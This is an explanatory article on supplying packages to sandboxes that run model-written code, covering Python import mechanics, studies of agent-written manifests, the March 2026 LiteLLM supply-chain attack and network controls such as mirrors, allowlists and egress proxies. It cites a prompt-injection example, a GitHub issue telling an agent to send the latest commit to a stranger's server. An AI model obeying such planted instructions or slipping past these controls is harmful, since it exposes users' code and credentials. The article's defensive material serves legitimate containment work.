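# Package access in sandboxes that run model-written code

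## How a program in a sandbox gets its packages

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program runs with limited access to files, the network and the machine that hosts it. Companies and researchers who let language models write programs usually run those programs in a sandbox, because the code often runs before anyone has read it, and a careless line could delete files or send a password to a stranger. Much of this code relies on packages, which are named, versioned bundles of code that a package manager can install. A Python program that processes a table of sales figures will probably begin with `import pandas`, since pandas is the usual library for tables. pepy.tech recorded about 707 million downloads of pandas over 30 days in late 2026, including downloads by automated build systems.

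A program that imports pandas on its first line stops there unless the sandbox already has pandas or something fetches it first. The operator, the person or organisation that configures the sandbox and is responsible for it, decides whether anything can fetch it.

### One calculation or many turns

Some model-written code does a single calculation, such as finding the mean and standard deviation of ten numbers. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, as the company documented it on 15 November 2026, suits this kind of work. It gives the model a Linux container (a walled-off space for running programs on a shared machine) with Python 3.11, one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet connection. The model can use pandas and some two dozen other libraries that Anthropic preinstalled, but it cannot download anything else.

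An agent is a model that works in a loop. It issues a command and uses the output to choose the next one, until it declares the task finished or runs out of turns. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, built a deliberately bare sandbox for agents. It was a container with Python, a few scientific libraries, internet access and three tools: a command line, a file editor and a command for finishing. The models had to install anything else themselves. The stronger ones took 12.6 turns per task on average. In chemistry, 18.4% of their turns either fetched something from the network or installed a package.

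In one of those chemistry runs, the model had to predict properties of molecules from their names alone. On its first turn it installed RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, but the import failed because RDKit conflicted with the version of NumPy (Python's basic library for numerical arrays) already in the sandbox. The model then installed Java, looked up and installed OPSIN, a program that turns chemical names into structures, and had a structure to work with by turn 18. An operator could hardly have listed the right packages in advance, since the model turned to OPSIN only after RDKit had failed.

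### From a failed import to a working one

Suppose the sandbox has Python but not pandas, and the program begins with `import pandas`.

According to Python's *The import system*, the interpreter first looks for a module in a cache of those the running program has already imported. It then tries a series of finders. One locates modules built into Python, another locates "frozen" modules that ship with the interpreter, and the last searches `sys.path`, a list made up mostly of directories on disk. If none of them finds the module, Python raises a `ModuleNotFoundError`, which ends the run unless the program handles it. With the default settings, Python does not look online for the missing package or install it.

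A missing package can also stop a program halfway through if the program imports it lazily. Python 3.15, which came out on 9 October 2026, lets a programmer write `lazy import pandas`, which delays loading pandas until the program first uses the name.

To continue, a person or an agent has to run a package manager, in this case with `pip install pandas`. Python's standard package manager, pip, works in four stages: it identifies what the user asked for, resolves dependencies, builds any packages that need building, and installs the results.

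The first two stages depend on a registry, a service that stores packages and serves them by name. pip uses PyPI, the public Python Package Index, unless an operator configures a different one. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API* defines how pip and the registry communicate. pip converts the package name to a standard form (lower case, single hyphens) and requests the page for that name, which lists the project's files. Each entry normally includes a hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. It may also give the Python versions the file supports and whether the maintainers have withdrawn ("yanked") it. pip then picks the newest stable version that satisfies the constraints it was given.

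A version of a package usually has more than one file. For example, PyPI's *pandas* page lists one source archive of 5.9 MB and 57 prebuilt files for version 3.1.0, released on 22 October 2026. The prebuilt files differ by Python version, operating system and processor. A sandbox running Python 3.11 on an ordinary Linux server needs only one of these 58 files.

According to pandas' *Installation*, pandas requires NumPy and python-dateutil, a library for handling dates, so pip fetches both and installs them before pandas. Packages that the project didn't name but that another package needs are called transitive dependencies. The set changes from version to version. pandas 2.3.3 also required two time-zone packages, pytz and tzdata. The current version no longer requires pytz, and it needs tzdata only on Windows and in Pyodide, a build of Python for web browsers.

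Prebuilt Python packages come as wheels, a format whose files only need to be moved to the right place, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*. A source archive must be built first, so pip passes it to a build tool, setuptools by default, which runs the package's own `setup.py`. The package author's code can therefore run during installation, before any program imports the package. Packages for other languages can also include install scripts, which the package manager runs during installation.

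Once the files are in a directory on `sys.path`, the program can start again. This time a finder locates pandas. Python creates a module object, adds it to the cache, runs `__init__.py` from the pandas directory, and binds the module to the name `pandas`. Importing a package therefore also runs code, with whatever access the program has.

Even after its imports succeed, a program can still fail because a package is missing. pandas has many optional dependencies that only particular functions use. For example, `DataFrame.to_markdown()` needs a package called tabulate. If tabulate is missing, pandas raises an `ImportError` only when the program calls that function, which may be an hour into the run.

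### What a manifest fixes and what a lock file fixes

In a fresh sandbox, the command `pip install pandas` installs the newest stable version of pandas, so the result changes as new versions come out. At least eight came out between 21 January and 4 November 2026. According to pandas' *What's new in 3.0.5 (July 22, 2026)*, the wheels for one of them, version 3.0.4, could crash on Python 3.14 because the developers had built them against an incompatible version of NumPy. The *pandas* page of piwheels, a service that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, dates version 3.0.4 to 28 June and marks it as yanked. A program that ran well in a new sandbox on 27 June could have crashed, unchanged, in another new sandbox two days later.

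Projects guard against this with two kinds of file. A manifest declares the packages that the project needs. In Python it is usually `requirements.txt` or `pyproject.toml`, and an entry can be a bare name, a range such as `pandas>=3.0`, or an exact version such as `pandas==3.0.3`, which is known as pinning. If a manifest pins only pandas, the NumPy version can still change, and the trouble with 3.0.4 was in how those two packages worked together. A lock file avoids this by recording the exact version, and usually the hash, of every installed package, including transitive dependencies. Bite Code's *What's up Python?* reports that pip can now write a lock file itself.

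A short script from a model may come with neither file, so the operator has to infer the packages it needs from its import lines alone. Even when a model writes a manifest, it may leave packages out, an error that researchers have measured.

### Import names and package names

Import lines don't reliably show which packages to install, because the name a program imports can differ from the package's name in the registry. For example, the image library Pillow is imported as `PIL`. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* explains that Pillow began as a fork, or independent continuation, of a library called PIL and kept the old import name so that existing users could switch easily. The package attrs provides two modules, `attrs` and `attr`, and `attr` has an older interface.

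PyPI requires every package name to be unique, but it doesn't require the name to match the modules inside. Two unrelated packages may both provide a module called `foo`, and the package called `foo` may provide something else. The Python Packaging User Guide therefore advises against installing `foo` just because a program contains `import foo`, since the result may be an unintended or malicious package. This advice applies to sandboxes that take the shortcut of catching each `ModuleNotFoundError`, installing whatever package has the same name as the missing module, and trying again. The shortcut works for pandas, but with other names it means running a stranger's code based on a guess, and the guess is less reliable when the model has invented the name.

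### Programs that run and harm that stays contained

An operator wants programs in a sandbox to run, and wants any harm they do to stay inside it. A March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many companies' language models, illustrates how helping programs run can make harm harder to contain.

The attackers obtained an access token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), two releases of LiteLLM then appeared on the registry with code that collected credentials and sent them to a remote server. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that version 1.82.7 had the code in an ordinary module, so it ran only when a program imported the package, while version 1.82.8 had it in a `.pth` file. Python reads such files whenever it starts and executes any line in them that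 begins with `import`. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack, explains that once version 1.82.8 was on disk, the code ran with every Python process, whether or not the program used LiteLLM. PyPI describes the malware only as running on install, and Willison's account, which names the files, is probably more exact.

(Python 3.15 has begun to phase out these lines. It prefers `.start` files, which name a function for Python to call at start-up. That makes start-up code easier to inspect, but a package can still have some.)

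An operator who cares mainly that programs run might let the sandbox install the newest version of anything on PyPI. During the attack, a program in that sandbox that asked for LiteLLM would have received the malicious release, because pip takes the newest version that fits. A program that asked for a package that depends on LiteLLM could also have received it. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in the 46 minutes they were available. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which set no version limit that would have kept the bad releases out. The download count doesn't show how many victims there were, since one automated system can download the same file many times. What the code could steal would also have depended on what the operator had left in the sandbox, and this kind of attack can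 steal little from a sandbox with no credentials in it.

An operator who cares mainly about containment could cut off the network entirely, as Anthropic does for its code execution tool. Running programs could then download nothing from PyPI, whether malicious or sound. But the chemistry agent would have stopped at its first turn, without RDKit, Java or OPSIN. It is hard to say how much cutting off the network would reduce performance in general. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, six of seven models did better on chemistry with the sandbox than without it, by 0.5 to 14.4 percentage points, and the seventh did worse. That comparison covers the whole sandbox, so it does not isolate the value of installing packages.

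A middle course is to choose the packages beforehand. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* reproduces a statement from LiteLLM's developers that customers who ran the official Docker image (a ready-made container with its software already inside) were unaffected, because its dependencies were pinned to fixed versions. Choosing packages beforehand takes preparation and storage. Cheng and colleagues put the space for images tailored to thousands of separate programming tasks at up to 6 TB, compared with about 1.1 GB for the single image that all their agents shared. Somebody also has to revisit the choices, because pinning can keep a faulty version in place. A sandbox pinned to pandas 3.0.4, for example, would have kept crashing after the repaired version came out.

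## Working out which packages and versions the programs need

An operator who wants to choose packages beforehand has to estimate what the programs will import. One easy way is to have the model write some typical programs, each with a manifest, and install whatever the manifests list. But a model's manifest often leaves out packages the program loads and sometimes lists ones the program never uses. A second run of the same task will usually produce a different list.

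Human programmers often fail to list the packages their code needs, too. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine code, text and results) did not document their external dependencies. Models learn from public code, so they may have picked up the habit there.

### Declared, installed and loaded packages

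In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) distinguish three sets of packages. The declared set (D) contains the packages that the agent's first manifest lists. The installed set (I) contains everything the package manager has put on disk once the agent has finished its repairs, including transitive dependencies. The loaded set (L) contains the packages whose files the program opens when it runs.

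Four measures compare these sets. Here |D| is the number of packages in D, and D \ L is the set of packages in D but not in L.

- Phantom rate = |D \ L| / |D|, the share of declared packages that the program never loads.
- Hidden rate = |L \ D| / |L|, the share of loaded packages that the manifest did not declare.
- Bloat rate = |I \ L| / |I|, the share of installed packages that the program never loads.
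- Inflation ratio = |I| / |D|, the number of installed packages for each declared one.

Vangala and Malik illustrate the inflation ratio with a manifest that lists only pandas. pip also installs NumPy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six, so one declared package becomes six installed ones and the ratio is 6. (That list fits pandas 2. For the current pandas on Linux, the ratio would be 4.)

They also score each manifest as a prediction of which packages the program loaded. Precision (P) is the share of declared packages that the program loaded, and recall (R) is the share of loaded packages that the manifest declared. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), which equals 1 for a perfect manifest.

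A low score doesn't always mean that anything went wrong. Suppose the pandas program loads everything that pip installed except tzdata. Precision is 1 because the program loaded pandas, the only package the manifest names, but recall is only 1/5, so F1 is 0.33. The manifest still worked, because hidden packages are often transitive dependencies, which pip installs without anyone naming them.

### A thousand runs in clean containers

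Vangala and Malik gave 50 programming tasks to three agents: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist. The tasks included computing statistics from a table, encrypting files and resizing images, and none needed an outside service. Each agent did every task in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, which made 600 projects. Claude Code then repeated its 200 projects twice, bringing the total to 1,000 runs.

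Each program ran in a fresh Ubuntu container that had the tools for its language, a tracing program and little else. The prompt described this clean machine and asked for a manifest of all direct and transitive dependencies, pinned to exact versions. When a program failed, the researchers pasted the error into the conversation and let the agent try again, up to ten times. They did all of this by hand because they thought an automated harness might hide some kinds of failure.

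The table gives the share of projects that ran on the first attempt, followed by the share that ran after repairs.

| Agent | Python | Java | JavaScript | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86%, then 100% | 18%, then 100% | 96%, then 100% | 36%, then 100% |
| Codex | 88%, then 100% | between 44% and 88%, then 100% | 88%, then 100% | 44%, then 94% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 32%, then 100% | about 50%, then 96% | 84%, then 100% | 80%, then 98% |

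(Vangala and Malik give only a range for Codex's first attempts in Java. The figure for Gemini in Java follows from its repair rate.)

The paper describes Python as the language with the highest first-attempt success, but its figures put JavaScript ahead, with an average of 89% against Python's 69%. Most repairs took one to three rounds, and almost all the longer ones were in C++. So an agent that sees its errors and can install packages will get nearly all of these programs running. In a sandbox without a package source, the first-attempt figures are probably the better guide, at least for programs that need something the image lacks.

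#### What the manifests got wrong

Manifests scored an average F1 of 0.765 for Python, 0.708 for Java and only 0.219 for JavaScript. About 49% of the packages declared in JavaScript manifests were phantom, and about 62% of the packages the programs loaded were hidden. JavaScript projects also grew the most during installation, with a mean inflation ratio of 11.4, compared with 3.97 for Java and 2.06 for Python. In some projects, three declared packages resulted in more than 140 installed ones.

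These scores are a poor guide to whether a program will run. Gemini's JavaScript manifests had an F1 of 0.005, yet 84% of its JavaScript projects ran on the first try. npm, the usual JavaScript package manager, installs transitive dependencies automatically, and a package that the program never loads rarely stops it from running.

The scores matter more to an operator who uses the manifests to build an image or an allowlist (a list of the only packages permitted). In Python, the most common hidden packages were six, python-dateutil and pytz, all of which pip installs along with pandas 2. An allowlist copied from the manifests would let pip fetch pandas but not six, so the installation would fail. Phantom packages take up space in the image, and somebody has to check them for security problems even though no program uses them.

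#### Libraries that the agents assumed were there

C++ has no standard package manager, and C++ programs often use system libraries, which the operating system's package manager installs. Common ones such as OpenSSL, libcurl and SQLite were deliberately left out of the containers. A missing system library caused 33 of the 70 first-attempt failures in C++, with 28 from Claude Code, five from Codex and none from Gemini. The agents fixed all 33 after seeing the error.

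Python programs can also need system libraries. For example, pyzbar, which reads barcodes, needs libzbar0, and opencv-python, an image-processing package, needs libGL. `pip install pyzbar` does not install libzbar0, so an operator who collects only Python package names will miss it.

#### Packages that the tasks didn't need

Vangala and Malik marked in advance the tasks that a programmer could do with only the standard library, the modules that come with the language. Claude Code declared at least one external package on 91.8% of these tasks, averaged over the four languages. Codex did so much less often in Python and JavaScript, but still added packages to more than half of the marked C++ tasks. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the agents to include a dependency file.

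An earlier comparison suggests that the habit does not depend on this prompt. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that, depending on the model, 35–45% of the benchmark tasks for which models imported NumPy had reference solutions that did not use it. Logs of what programs import therefore include packages that the tasks don't require. An operator may still want to install NumPy in such cases, because the program will stop without it.

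#### Three runs, three lists

The agents rarely declared the same packages. For the same task in the same language, two agents declared entirely different packages 53% of the time, averaged over the four languages. Codex and Gemini overlapped least in JavaScript, where they had about 7% of their combined packages in common.

Claude Code's three runs also never all declared the same set of packages in the 183 cases that Vangala and Malik could compare, even though the comparison ignored version numbers. For a Python task, the three runs together named 5.5 packages on average, but only 0.2 appeared in all three, so most tasks had no package common to every run. Some of the variation could come from how thoroughly each run listed transitive dependencies. But that can hardly explain why the runs shared so few packages, because a longer list would still include the top-level package that requires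 the others.

A model may use different packages for the same task on different runs, so an operator learns little from a single run. Running ten tasks five times each will show which alternatives the model uses, and the image may need several packages that do the same job.

#### Limits of the trace

To find the loaded set, Vangala and Malik recorded every file that the program opened and matched the file paths to packages. This method misses header-only C++ libraries because the compiler builds their code into the program, leaving no separate file to open. The JSON library nlohmann_json appeared in 65 successful C++ manifests, and the trace counted it as phantom each time. The F1 of 0.018 for C++ manifests therefore mostly reflects the method and does not show that nearly all C++ declarations are wrong.

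A trace also covers only the path the program took on that run. Two of the phantom entries in Python were for tabulate, an optional package that pandas needs for `to_markdown()`. A package like this can appear unnecessary in a run that never uses it, but if it isn't installed, a later run that needs it can fail.

The 50 tasks were also self-contained. Programs that scrape websites or query databases would need other packages. Vangala and Malik expect vaguer prompts to produce worse manifests, but they did not test this. Vaguer prompts might not do worse, because a prompt that requires an exact version of every transitive dependency gives the agent more chances to get one wrong.

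### How often a missing package is the cause

The first-attempt figures include every kind of failure, and Vangala and Malik sorted the causes only for C++. A year earlier, the same group had sorted them more fully in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025). They had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini write 300 projects in Python, JavaScript and Java. In a clean environment, 68.3% of the projects ran without help. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

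Of the 95 projects that failed, 50 had bugs in the code, such as wrong file paths or uninitialised variables, and another 16 were too malformed to process. Only 10 failed because the manifest left out a package, so installing every package the programs could need would have fixed about one failed project in ten. Where a package was missing, adding what the program needed typically took two or three rounds. Debugging a failed project of any kind by hand took about 15 minutes on average.

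In one machine-learning project, the agent declared scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib, but the program also imported the undeclared NumPy and loaded 52 packages in all. The paper's averages for loaded packages per declared package are less useful because they contradict each other. It gives both 9.5 and 18.4 for Java, and both 1.0 and 9.7 for JavaScript.

The two studies also differ on which agent does well in which language. In 2025, all of Gemini's Python projects and 80% of Claude Code's Java projects ran at the first attempt. In 2026, the figures were 32% and 18%. The tasks, agent versions and prompts had all changed, and only the later prompt included an explicit request for exact versions of transitive dependencies. The agents may have pinned versions that would not install, though neither study tested this. Neither table is a good basis for choosing an agent for a particular language.

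Missing packages cause a larger share of failures when an agent sets up an existing project. *HerAgent* (2026) classified these setup failures and attributed 45.6% to incomplete dependencies, a category that also includes missing build tools and local files. Dependency conflicts accounted for another 17.5%, and missing system tools for 6.3%. The agent's own coding mistakes matter less here because the code and its requirements already exist.

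### Code for the wrong version

A program can name the right package and still fail because the model wrote it for another version of that package. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for a program that uses LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, to answer questions about a PDF file. The program imported `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders`, but LangChain's developers have moved that class to `langchain_community.document_loaders`, so the import fails. Two other import lines had similar faults.

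Majdoub and colleagues checked 100 generated files that used LangChain and similar frameworks, and found at least one import-related error in 84 of them. The most common error, accounting for 93 of 228 instances, was importing something that exists from the wrong path. The 84% figure is probably close to a worst case, because the researchers picked frameworks that change quickly and counted unused imports as errors, although these are often harmless.

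#### Versions that models choose from memory

*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow. When the models had to write a `requirements.txt` file, they specified versions for between 6% and 59% of the packages, depending on the model. When they had to put a version in a comment beside each import, they usually specified versions much more often, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 6% to 95%.

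The versions in the comments were old. For each model, the median version had come out 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended. A likely reason is that a release from a few years ago appears in far more public code than a recent one. Some versions had never existed. Several models specified opencv-python 4.8.0, for example, although the real releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74.

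Old package versions often fail to install on a newer Python. Python 3.12 removed distutils, a module that many older packages need during installation. Wang and colleagues showed the effect on tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems with tests. With the package versions that DeepSeek-V3.2 had put in its comments, 91% of its programs installed and passed an automatic check of their library calls on Python 3.10, but only 34% did on Python 3.12.

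They kept the code the same and tried nearby releases to see whether the code or the version had caused the failure. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of the cases they examined, depending on the model. They tried at most three releases in either direction, so a wider search could have fixed more.

Supplying the versions helped much more. Wang and colleagues put an exact version of each library into the prompt, usually the newest one with no known vulnerability. The share of programs that installed and passed the automatic check rose from between 16% and 77%, depending on the model, to between 79% and 92%. The share that passed the BigCodeBench tests rose from between 6% and 49% to between 32% and 52%. But GPT-5.4, which had been the best at choosing versions, dropped from 48.6% to 46.7% on those tests.

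#### Versions that the operator has chosen

In that experiment, the researchers installed the versions the model listed, so much of the gain came from the model naming versions that could be installed. An operator with a finished image has a different problem, because the versions are already installed and the code has to work with them.

In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted tasks from BigCodeBench to 601 combinations of library versions, told the models which versions they had, and ran the resulting code in a matching environment. GPT-4.1-mini solved 27.8% of the tasks at the first attempt and DeepSeek-V3 solved 23.9%. When the models instead had to adapt working code from one set of versions to another, GPT-4.1-mini solved 53.3% and DeepSeek-V3 solved 66.2%. So a short example that works in the image may help more than a list of versions alone.

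In a preliminary analysis by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4.1's failure rate rose by roughly 40% on library versions released after its training data ended. Every prompt in the study listed the versions, so the results don't show how much listing them helped. The models tested are now old, and current ones would presumably do better, but newer models will still have to work with libraries that have changed since their training.

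Documentation helps with such changes, though not always by much. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 older models on 270 changes to Python libraries, all more recent than most of the models' training data. Excluding answers that ignored the change altogether, 42.6% ran when the prompt only described the change, and 66.4% ran when it also included the full documentation. Majdoub and colleagues cut library errors by 38% to 55% with a system that looked up documentation and then checked the code.

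Wang and colleagues, by contrast, gained almost nothing by adding descriptions of library functions to prompts that already had the versions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, retrieved documentation raised a small Llama model's score on new code only from 14.6% to 15.2%. The results may differ because Ashik and colleagues supplied the page for the exact function that had changed, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for descriptions that resembled the question and often retrieved functions that the program didn't need. It seems sensible to give the model notes on the few libraries that cause trouble and leave out general documentation for the rest.

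### Choosing what to preinstall

Public data can suggest a first list of packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by five coding agents. In Python, the agents most often imported pytest, a testing tool, which appeared in 812 pull requests. It was followed by pydantic, which checks the structure of data, with 279, and crewai, a framework for building agents, with 264. NumPy and the requests package had 125 each, and pandas had 60.

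An operator whose users analyse spreadsheets would want a very different order, with pandas near the top and probably no crewai. The Python pull requests imported 948 different external packages, and the ten most common made up only about a third of all uses, a rough estimate based on the paper's averages.

Only 2.8% of these agents' Python pull requests added a dependency to the project's manifest, presumably because most of the projects already had the packages they needed. If a sandbox serves one established project, that project's manifest and lock file are the best starting point. A sandbox for programs written from scratch needs a broader set, and the operator has to work out which packages to include.

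#### Log the imports

The operator can start with a trial sandbox that allows installations and contains no credentials or private data. The trial should use real requests from the people the sandbox will serve, and run each one several times because the model's choices vary a lot from run to run. The operator then extracts the import lines from every program the model writes, including programs that fail, since a failed import is equally good evidence of demand for a package.

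The next step is to turn import names into package names. Wang and colleagues used a table from pipreqs, a tool that infers a project's requirements from its code. The table covers 1,157 packages whose import and package names differ, such as scikit-learn, which programs import as `sklearn`. A person should look up any name missing from the table before anyone installs it, because the model may have invented it.

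#### Trace what the programs load

Import lines don't show system libraries or packages that another library loads on demand. On Linux, a tracing tool such as strace can record the files a program opens, as in Vangala and Malik's experiment. Paths under `site-packages` identify Python packages, and files ending in `.so` include the shared system libraries.

The trace, by contrast, misses imports on branches the program didn't reach, so the operator should keep any package that appears in either record and drop one only if it stays unused over many runs.

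#### Preinstall the common set

Counting the programs that use each package, rather than the import lines, keeps one long project from distorting the ranking. The useful measure is the share of programs whose required packages are all in the image. Suppose each program needs three packages, and the image has 90% of the packages that programs need. If the missing packages are spread randomly across programs, only about 73% of programs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) will have all three. The operator can add packages in order of demand, recalculating this share each time, and stop when another package would help too few programs to justify its size and upkeep.

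pip should install the chosen packages together, so that it can find versions that work with one another, and the image should also include the system libraries from the trace. Where a library has recently changed its interface, an older release that its developers still maintain may suit the model better than the newest one. That has to be weighed against security, because Wang and colleagues found known vulnerabilities in many of the older versions that models prefer.

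#### Tell the model the exact versions

The prompt or tool description should state the Python version and list the installed packages with their exact versions. A script can generate the list by running `pip list` in the finished image, which avoids copying errors. For a library like LangChain, it is worth adding a line or two on what has moved, or a short example that runs in the image. The operator can also ask the model to use the standard library where it is enough, although none of these studies tested whether models comply.

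The script should run again whenever the image is rebuilt. Otherwise the model will keep writing code for versions that the sandbox no longer has.

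## Deciding what the sandbox may reach on the network

Even a carefully chosen image will lack something that a program needs, so the operator has to decide whether the sandbox may fetch it and from where. Five arrangements are common, ranging from no connection to full internet access. A more open sandbox lets more programs run, but it also gives a harmful program more places to fetch code from and send data to.

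Default network settings differ widely between products and change often. Much of the documentation is undated, so an operator should check a setting before relying on it.

### No network at all

The strictest choice is to preinstall everything and block network access, as Anthropic does for its code execution tool. Thirteen of the preinstalled libraries handle spreadsheets, slides, Word documents and PDF files, so Anthropic presumably expects people to bring their own files and ask questions about them.

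According to Google Cloud's *Code Execution*, Google's sandbox has no network access either, and users can't install their own libraries. The sandbox starts in under a second and comes with nearly 140 packages, from TensorFlow to a chess library. The page is undated, but some of the listed versions come from April 2026. It still lists pandas 2.2.3, although pandas 3 was already out by then. The list also includes requests, a library for fetching web pages, which can't fetch anything in this sandbox. Because requests is installed, a model may write code that relies on a connection, so the prompt should say that there isn't one.

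OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that blocking network access on a user's own machine stops commands from uploading the data they can read, but also from downloading dependencies. Commands can still cause some harm outside the sandbox through the files they change. In OpenAI's example, an agent alters the installed copy of Prettier, a code formatter, and the user's editor later runs that copy outside the sandbox.

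This arrangement fits short calculations and work on private files, where the operator can predict most of the packages.

### Network during setup, none while the agent works

An operator can also open the network just long enough to install packages. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* (undated) describes this process in Codex cloud, where OpenAI's coding agent works on a project in a hosted container. Codex creates the container and copies in the project's code. It then runs a setup script that has internet access and typically calls pip or npm. When the script has finished, Codex applies the operator's network setting and starts the agent. The agent's internet access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access* (also undated).

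This suits an established project, whose manifest and lock file already list what it needs, better than it suits exploratory work. The chemistry agent that turned to OPSIN after RDKit failed would have been stuck, because nobody would have thought to include OPSIN in the setup script.

The split limits the agent but offers little protection against packages the setup script installs. Codex gives the operator's secrets, such as the password for a private registry, to the setup script and removes them before the agent starts. A malicious package is therefore most dangerous during setup, when it can reach both the secrets and the internet. If a setup script had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 during the March 2026 attack, any Python process later in the script could have run the malicious code and sent the secrets out.

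Other products handle setup differently. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the setup script has the same network access as the agent, so installations in the script fail if the operator chooses no network. In GitLab's agent platform, the setup script runs outside the sandbox and can read every variable in the job's environment, including an access token belonging to the user who started the job. In an undated article, GitLab advises operators to require a security reviewer to approve any change to that script.

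### A mirror that the operator controls

A mirror is an operator-controlled copy of all or a chosen part of a registry. If the sandbox can reach only the mirror, an agent can install packages during a task without a connection to the public internet.

Willison, in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (26 January 2026), reported that ChatGPT's container could not make outbound requests, yet `pip install` and `npm install` both worked. In one test, npm added 41 packages in two seconds. Willison asked ChatGPT to explore its environment, and it reported settings that direct pip, npm and uv (another Python installer) to an internal OpenAI server. Willison found no official documentation of the feature, so these details rest on ChatGPT's report.

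The Python and npm sources on that server are named `pypi-public` and `npm-public`, which suggests that they pass on whatever the public registries hold. A mirror like that limits where the sandbox can connect, but a malicious release on PyPI could still come through it. To keep bad packages out, the operator has to choose which packages and versions the mirror serves.

Switching a sandbox to a mirror can be a small change. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI coding agent* (updated 18 March 2026) advises operators to replace `pypi.org` in the network policy with the address of their internal registry. They should also remove `files.pythonhosted.org`, which stores PyPI's files, or the sandbox can still download from it directly. The mirror then has to serve the files itself. If it copies only PyPI's listings, which link to the public file host, every download will fail.

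GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that administrators could add an internal registry to one allowlist covering all of an organization's repositories.

Somebody has to run the mirror and keep it up to date. The mirror also has its own network connections. GitLab points out that every service on an allowlist extends what the sandbox can reach, since an agent that takes over the service can use its connections too. The mirror should therefore have only the access it needs to fetch packages. Running one is probably worth the effort for a company whose agents handle private code and need to install packages as they work.

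### An allowlist of public registries

An operator who doesn't want to run a mirror can let the sandbox reach the public registries and block everything else. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* (undated) describes four levels of access for Claude Code's cloud sessions: None, Trusted, Full and Custom. The default, Trusted, is an allowlist of about 200 entries. It covers package registries for a dozen or so languages, along with code hosts, container registries, cloud providers and monitoring services. The Python group has eight entries, of which an ordinary `pip install` needs only two.

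GitHub limits its Copilot cloud agent's network access with a firewall. The firewall and its recommended allowlist are both on by default, and the allowlist covers package registries, container registries and certificate authorities. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The reviewer can then see that a package was missing, and may be able to tell why the agent used an unusual workaround.

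Docker's sandboxes have had more than one default network policy. Docker's *Network policies*, an older page for Docker Desktop 4.58 and later, describes a default that permitted all web traffic except to private addresses. Confusingly, the page calls this permissive setting "allowlist mode" and the strict one "denylist mode". Docker's newer *Local policy* page (undated) describes three presets that the user chooses from: Open, Balanced and Locked Down. Balanced allows requests to an allowlist of registries, code hosts, cloud services and similar destinations. The sandbox blocks any other request and asks the user for approval.

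An allowlist is easy to set up and lets an agent install nearly any public package, so it suits general work on code that isn't especially sensitive. But it is less effective at containing a harmful program than its strictness suggests, for reasons that depend on how its proxy works.

### Open access

In Sail Research's *Network policy* (undated), sandboxes have public internet access by default, but the operator can choose an allowlist or no network when creating one.

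With open access, an operator seldom has to investigate a failed download, but an agent that reads a malicious instruction can act on it at once. OpenAI gives the example of a GitHub issue with an instruction to run a command that sends the project's latest commit to a stranger's server. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's security testers in January 2026, lists control over outbound traffic as mandatory for agents, alongside two limits on writing files.

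Open access makes sense for a short-lived sandbox with no credentials and no private data, such as the trial sandbox an operator uses to log imports. Even there, the operator should block private addresses, as Docker's old default did. Otherwise a program could reach other machines on the operator's network, or the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials.

### How an egress proxy decides on a request

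Allowlists usually depend on an egress proxy, a server that receives the sandbox's outbound traffic and can refuse to forward it. The proxy has to be the only way out, or a program could bypass it. In the local sandbox of Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, the proxy runs outside the sandbox, and programs inside have a single channel to it.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, makes unusually detailed decisions about network access. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* and *Security Best Practices* (both undated) describe them. Suppose pip tries to reach `pypi.org`.

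1. pip's connection goes to the proxy. (OpenShell exempts one address, which it uses for calls to the language model.)
2. The proxy works out which program opened the connection. It asks the operating system for the program's path, looks at the parent processes, and reads the command line in case the program is a script. It also takes a fingerprint of each program on first use and refuses the connection if the file has changed since.
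3. The proxy looks for a block in the policy that lists both the destination and the program. If a block lets pip reach PyPI, curl (a general download tool) still can't, unless some block pairs curl with PyPI.
4. If no block matches, the proxy refuses the connection and logs the host, port, program and reason.
5. If a block matches and has rules about web requests, the proxy decrypts the traffic and checks each request against them. Without such rules, it passes the data through unread.

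#### Rules for single programs

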